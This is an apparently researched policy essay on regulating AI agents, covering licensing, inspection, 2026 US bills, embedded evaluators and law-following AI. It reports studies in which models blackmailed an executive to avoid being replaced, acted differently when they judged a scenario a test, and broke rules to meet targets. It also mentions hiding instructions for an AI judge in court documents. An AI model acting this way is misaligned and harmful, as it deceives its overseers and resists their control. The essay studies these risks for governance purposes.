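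Litigants could also learn to manipulate an AI judge. A company could test a thousand versions of its argument on a similar model and file the one that won most often, or hide instructions for the judge in a document. Litigants can't easily rehearse like this against a human judge. The tribunal would also have a conflict of interest if it ran on a model made by one of the parties, as it might in a claim against a large AI developer.

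Software could make the first decision in small claims for money, provided that either side can ask for a human decision at no extra charge and the tribunal publishes its error rate. A human should decide any case where a mistake would be hard to reverse, such as one that could lead to the permanent deletion of an AI system with interests of its own. Human judges should also hear the first cases about vague instructions in open court, even when the sums are small. Arbitration is usually private and sets no precedent, so if an arbitrator decided whether an AI agent told to "restock the kitchen" was authorized to buy two ovens, the next wholesaler with the same dispute would have to argue the question again.

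## Regulators, and the education of people and AI agents

Regulators can step in earlier than courts, which can decide whether "restock the kitchen" covered buying two ovens only after the ovens have arrived and somebody has sued. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application for the US Food and Drug Administration, thought the safety evidence was poor and kept asking for more. While the company waited, doctors in Germany and Australia connected the drug with severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide but only about 17 in the United States, where the company had given samples to doctors.

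A regulator can also demand information that no litigant has. The wholesaler might obtain the log of one order, but an agency with power over the developer could compare a hundred thousand orders and find that last month's update made the agent more likely to buy equipment.

### Licensing agents by field

Hadfield and Koh write that licensing agents for work in law, finance or critical infrastructure "may be necessary" for markets to work efficiently, because general-purpose agents behave unpredictably and ordinary contracts control them poorly. Doctors and lawyers need licences for a related reason. Patients, for example, can't judge a surgeon's skill in advance, so a professional body examines surgeons before they practise and can revoke their licences afterwards.

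Examiners can test an agent on many more jobs than they can a trainee surgeon. To show with 95% confidence that an agent makes a serious error in fewer than one job in 1,000, an examiner needs about 3,000 test jobs without one. No medical school could watch a student perform 3,000 operations, but an agent might finish 3,000 purchasing jobs in an afternoon. The result is still reliable only if the test jobs represent the agent's real work well.

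An agent's licence would also go out of date faster than a surgeon's, because an operator can replace the agent's model overnight. The licence would have to cover a particular version and lapse after any significant change. It would also have to cover the whole agent, including the software around the model. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, explains that an agent combines a model with other software, called a harness. A good harness can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, so an examiner who tested only the model might misjudge what the agent can do.

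The record of human licensing is a reason to license AI agents in only a few fields. A 2015 White House review found that stricter licensing raised prices in nine of eleven studies but improved quality in only two of twelve. Established practitioners often write the entry rules, and they gain when fewer people can enter. A large AI company could similarly support an expensive examination that a small competitor could not afford. An agent that gives legal advice or controls a power station can do enough damage to justify the cost of an examination. A spending limit would probably be enough for an agent that buys cups and plates.

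### Inspecting the companies that build them

Hadfield and Koh argue that the most advanced AI models cannot be tested like cars, which a safety agency can buy and crash without visiting the factory. Universities and governments cannot afford to build their own copies of these models, and they need to know what data and training methods a company used as well as how the finished model behaves. Companies keep most of this information secret.

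Inspectors already enter drug factories and tax officials read company accounts, but they know which rules they are checking, and those rules determine what they may ask to see. Governments don't yet know whether or how to regulate advanced AI, so they would be asking for trade secrets partly to find out what the rules should be. Hadfield and Koh think economists have studied the case for trade secrecy much less than the case for patents, which makes it hard to say how much investment would be discouraged by giving governments this information.

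Access alone doesn't ensure honesty either. Hadfield and Koh point out that banks tend to game the stress tests that regulators set for them, and expect that AI companies could do the same. Volkswagen's engineers went further, writing software that recognised an emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust until the test was over. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem by measuring emissions on the road. The equivalent for AI would be inspecting without warning and examining records of what agents did for real customers.

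### A public agency or licensed private regulators?

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, proposes that governments license private firms to regulate AI companies. A government would set the results it wanted, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents, and each AI company would have to buy regulation from a licensed firm. The firms would compete to find cheaper or better ways to achieve those results, while the government checked their performance and withdrew the licences of those that failed.

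Private regulators can attract expertise by paying more than a government department, and they can change their methods without waiting for a new statute. Some supporters of the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, likewise want a competitive market of independent verifiers. But Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies that private regulators would oversee. That is a reason to look closely at the risk of capture, where a regulator starts to serve the industry it supervises.

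If three private regulators shared five large AI developers, one of them might have two clients. Losing either could cost it half its income, so it would have a strong reason to be lenient. The government could revoke its licence, but officials might hesitate because the other two regulators would have to take over its work.

Evidence from India suggests that how auditors are paid strongly affects what they report. Factories in Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) worked with the state regulator on an experiment with 473 plants. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the regulator assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central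 fund and rechecked some readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution.

Those auditors could measure a chimney's emissions and compare them with a legal limit. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies also rarely make precise claims about risk that an outsider could check. Random assignment would stop an AI company from choosing a lenient auditor, but rechecking an auditor's work is much less useful if two honest auditors could reach different answers.

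Public agencies also get captured by the industries they regulate. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission to restrain the railways, but it later protected them from competition. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found its examiners too deferential to the banks they supervised. An AI agency would have the added problem that its best staff could earn far more at the companies they inspected. It could offer high salaries, which cost money, and make departing staff wait before joining those companies, which puts off applicants.

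The choice between government and private regulators should depend partly on how many companies they must examine. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that a private system of assessors would have to be built from scratch, and that government-run assessment could be faster and more independent because there are only roughly five frontier developers. That seems right for the developers, but less so for the many thousands of businesses that will use agents, because no government agency could examine them all. Private regulators could do that work if the government assigned and paid them, as Gujarat's did.

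### Rules and bills at the end of 2026

Singapore has gone furthest in writing guidance specifically for agents. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, advises organisations to assess risks before deploying an agent, limit the tools and data it can reach, decide which actions need human approval, and tell users what the agent may do. The framework is voluntary, so the wholesaler in the café case could not have relied on it, except perhaps as evidence of what a careful business does.

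In the United States, the standards agency NIST began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper that month on how businesses could identify agents and control what they access. Technical standards are usually voluntary, but they can become binding if a contract, an insurer or a later statute requires them.

The European Union has binding law, but much of it does not apply yet. The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Its stricter duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that companies use to select job applicants or assess borrowers, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that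 orders kitchen supplies would probably fall outside both groups.

Congress has considered several versions of federal AI oversight. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes an early draft, the Great American AI Act, that would have overridden some state laws on model development for three years. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the draft's sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced the part about advanced models as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. That version would have required large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

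By December there were three main proposals, which Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in what developers would have to do:

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards.
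- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, which is closest to the rule that kept thalidomide off the American market.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm their models do to third parties without anyone intending it. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

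None of these is law. All three concern the developers of the most powerful models, so even if Congress passed them, a business that gave an ordinary agent a company credit card would see little change. A government with the power to block models also needs people who can tell which ones are dangerous. The Institute for Security and Technology makes this point about a framework that relies on CAISI, NIST's centre for testing AI. A requirement to assess models before release would be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every release.

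### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

While Congress debates, two developers have let in outside evaluators on terms they set themselves. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, would get access much like an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced assessments by four organisations on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI.

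| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, within an agreed scope |
| Who publishes | METR, and Anthropic cannot veto its findings | Apollo, in two reports |
| Who redacts | Anthropic, within preset categories that it interprets itself | OpenAI may request cuts to confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
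| What the evaluator may reveal about the limits | Whether Anthropic made redactions and whether important findings depended on them | How redactions affect its conclusions, and whether OpenAI refused to confirm what its staff said |

The last row, Apollo Research's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, may matter most. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency." *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo's terms also bar it from publishing what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that the company had skipped a test, Apollo would have to find the missing record or ask OpenAI to confirm the story before publishing it.

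METR's first results show both the value of the Anthropic arrangement and its weakness. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own threshold for early warning. A company that could veto findings might have kept that disagreement private. On the same day, METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason, that the information could speed up other developers, is plausible, but readers have to take METR's main conclusions largely on trust.

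In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of this. Mowshowitz agrees, though he welcomes the choice of evaluators. The arrangements also vary in purpose. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work to assess OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its work resembles consultancy more than inspection.

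The dispute escalated in early December, when Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that the limits could leave Apollo unable to say whether OpenAI's models can act against users, or whether safeguards would detect them doing so. Apollo could complain in public, but it had no power to compel OpenAI to hand anything over.

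Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom American regulators station inside large banks. But bank examiners work for the state, which can order a bank to change its conduct, while METR cannot order Anthropic to do anything. METR can publish its findings, whereas the law generally keeps bank examiners' reports secret. An AI regulator should be able both to order changes and to publish its findings. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including with funding and guarantees of access and independence. The Gujarat experiment suggests judging that proposal by whether someone other than the AI company would choose and pay the evaluator.

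### Training people to judge what AI produces

Inspectors, judges and café owners all need to recognise when an AI system has made a mistake. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide or use AI systems to do their best to ensure that their staff have a sufficient level of "AI literacy". The original duty set no examination and did not define "sufficient", so a company could comply by showing its staff a video. The Digital Omnibus then weakened the duty. The European Commission had argued that the duty burdened smaller companies, and its November 2025 draft of the Omnibus would have had governments encourage training instead of making companies provide it.

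People who work in courts have had little training in using AI. In 2023 UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, surveyed judges, prosecutors, lawyers and court staff in 96 countries. Of those surveyed, 44% had used AI tools for work, but only 9% said their organisation had issued guidance or offered training. UNESCO has since published a training toolkit for judges and, in December 2025, *Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals*, which sets out fifteen principles, including human oversight of decisions. Guidelines can include advice to check AI-drafted summaries, but judges need skill to do this, and the evidence on how to teach that skill is mixed.

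Some training may make people worse at working with AI. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) gave 758 management consultants business problems, including one designed so that GPT-4, a leading model at the time, would tend to get it wrong. Consultants who worked without AI solved that problem 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 solved it 70% of the time, and those who had also been briefly trained to write good instructions for it solved it 60% of the time. The training may have made the consultants more confident in GPT-4's answers without making them better at spotting bad ones.

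A longer course did not prevent the problem either. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Half of the doctors saw correct advice from a chatbot on six medical cases. The other half saw advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. The doctors who saw only correct advice scored 85% on average, and those who saw the errors scored 73%. Since every doctor had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

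Narrow training looks more promising. Katie Gray and colleagues (2025) spent about five minutes teaching people the typical flaws in AI-generated faces, such as misplaced teeth or odd hairlines. Ordinary participants correctly identified 31% of the fake faces without training and 51% with it. Trained participants still missed about half of the fakes, and image generators may soon stop making those mistakes.

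None of these experiments involved judges. Researchers still need to run a trial that trains some judges and not others, then tests months later how well both groups find errors planted in AI summaries and agent logs while handling a normal workload. They should also count the correct summaries that judges reject, because judges who distrust everything have not learned to tell accurate AI output from inaccurate output.

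Until such trials exist, courts and businesses could borrow a method from airport security. At airports, software inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage, which keeps screeners alert and measures how many they miss. A court that used AI summaries could plant a known error in one summary out of fifty and correct it before anyone relied on it. If reviewers caught only 40% of the planted errors, the court would know that its human oversight was weak. Accountants built a profession on examinations and the threat of expulsion, and people who supervise AI agents may eventually need a similar system. Whoever starts training these supervisors would also need to plan for later funding, as the founders of the Freedmen's Bureau schools discovered.

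### Teaching agents to refuse illegal acts

Human supervisors will miss some errors however well they are trained, so it would help if the agents themselves avoided illegal acts. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) notes that people are using autonomous agents, contrary to an old prediction that society would reject them until someone could credibly make them safe.

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter, makes the best-known proposal, which is that developers should build agents that refuse illegal acts even when those acts would benefit whoever the agents work for. O'Keefe and his co-authors worry about agents that are loyal to whoever controls them and will break the law when told to. Conscience or fear of prison might stop a human bookkeeper from falsifying accounts. An agent with neither would falsify them, and a dishonest employer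 could run a thousand copies of it.

Their main concern is high-stakes work, above all in government. Officials who want to use state power illegally have usually needed the cooperation of soldiers, police and clerks, some of whom refuse. An official with obedient AI agents would need fewer people. The proposal would bind agents to a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law, without making the agents legal persons or giving them rights.

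The idea has a basis in ordinary agency law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), which restates the proposal, explains that the law assumes human agents must themselves obey it, and that this stops principals from profiting by handing illegal work to someone else. An employee who commits fraud on a manager's orders is guilty along with the manager. Replacing the employee with software that has no such obligation removes this protection.

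An agent would need to know more than the text of the law. Suppose the café's agent finds a supplier selling ovens at a third of the usual price. Buying them is a crime if the buyer knows they are stolen. The agent would have to notice that the price was suspicious, find out which country's law applied and decide what further checks to make. Deciding whether the agent "knew" the ovens were stolen would be harder still. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that many laws depend on human concepts such as intent, which courts cannot easily apply to AI systems. A legislature could instead require agents to refuse goods that a reasonable buyer would think were probably stolen.

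Existing law may also permit acts that become harmful when agents do them at great speed or in great numbers. *Legal Alignment* gives the example of agents that learn to get around market manipulation rules written for human traders. An agent could obey every such rule and still do the damage the rules were meant to prevent, so legislators would have to amend the rules even if agents were taught to follow them.

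### Who decides when the law is unclear?

Lawyers disagree about many rules, and an agent cannot wait for a court to settle each one. Refusing every doubtful request would make it of little use to an honest business, but if it went ahead whenever it could think of a legal argument, it would behave like an unscrupulous lawyer.

One solution is for the agent to ask a human. If the café's agent handled 10,000 orders a year and asked about 2% of them, and each answer took ten minutes, the owner would spend about 33 hours a year answering, which a small business could manage. A company with ten million orders would need more than 33,000 hours, or about twenty full-time staff, and would be tempted to tell the agent to ask less often.

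The larger problem is that a developer's interpretation could become the rule in practice. If a company trained its model to treat a disputed tax clause as forbidding a deduction, millions of users might lose that deduction before any judge had considered the clause. Courts should have the final say, and developers should have to publish how their agents interpret disputed rules so that people can challenge them. Regulators could also answer questions in advance. American tax officials already issue private rulings on planned transactions. A similar office, which would have to work much faster, could issue rulings for agents to follow until a court disagreed.

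### Do agents obey the law under pressure?

An agent that knows the law may still break it when it conflicts with the agent's task. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving sixteen models from several developers control of email at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. In a follow-up experiment, adding instructions not to use personal information as leverage or endanger people reduced blackmail to 37%, a large drop but still far too high a rate for a crime.

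The scenario left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, so these rates are weak evidence of how often blackmail would occur in ordinary work. In a version that asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real, the model resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in under 7% of those where it said it was being tested. A licensing examiner who saw only the second kind of run would badly underestimate the risk.

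Miles Li and colleagues (2025) studied a more ordinary pressure, the demand to meet a target. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, they gave twelve models forty multi-step tasks in which breaking an ethical, legal or safety rule would improve a performance score. Each task had one version whose instructions demanded the result and another that only gave the model a reason to want a high score. The models broke the rules in 1.3% to 71.4% of runs, depending on the model, and nine of the twelve had rates between 30% and 50%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, one of the most capable models tested, had the highest rate. When later asked to assess such actions, models often recognised them as wrong.

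That last finding suggests that teaching agents more law would not be enough, because many of them already knew they were breaking a rule. The wide range is more encouraging, because it probably comes from how developers train their models, which a regulator could influence. One developer's model broke the rules in about one run in eighty, while others did so in one run in three. Both studies used simulations and models that developers have since replaced. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were newer, and they broke into a real company's systems.

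A regulator could use tests like these in licensing if it kept the scenarios secret and changed them often. Otherwise developers could train agents to pass the tests, and an agent might learn to obey the law only when it suspected someone was checking. Results from real work would be better evidence, but to get them the regulator would again need access to the companies' records.

### When the law is unjust

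An agent that always obeyed the law would be dangerous under a government that passed wicked laws. Apartheid South Africa used pass laws to control where Black people could live and work. Clerks and police had to enforce these laws, but some were slow, lenient or secretly helpful. A law-following agent in a pass office would have processed every arrest promptly. O'Keefe and co-authors value refusal when officials give illegal orders, but refusal can also protect people when the orders are legal.

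Their proposal is part of an answer, because it limits what an agent may do for its principal without obliging the agent to carry out every lawful order. A developer could build an agent that refused illegal acts and also some legal ones, such as helping to persecute people for their race. And because the agent would be bound by constitutional law as well as by statutes and orders, it should refuse a president's order to cancel an election that the constitution required.

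This works best where a constitution protects people and independent courts interpret it. South Africa's constitution under apartheid denied Black people the vote, so an agent that respected it would have had no legal ground to object. A government could also replace the judges and then cite the new judges' rulings. In either case, the agent would have to rely on its ethical limits, which the developer would have chosen. Some people will find it alarming that a private company could decide which laws a government's agents refuse to enforce.

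In ordinary commerce in a democracy, an agent that refuses to buy stolen goods is better than one that doesn't. Police, immigration and military work are different because mistakes there can take away people's freedom or lives. Governments should keep enough humans in those jobs that carrying out a cruel order, even a lawful one, still depends on people who could refuse.
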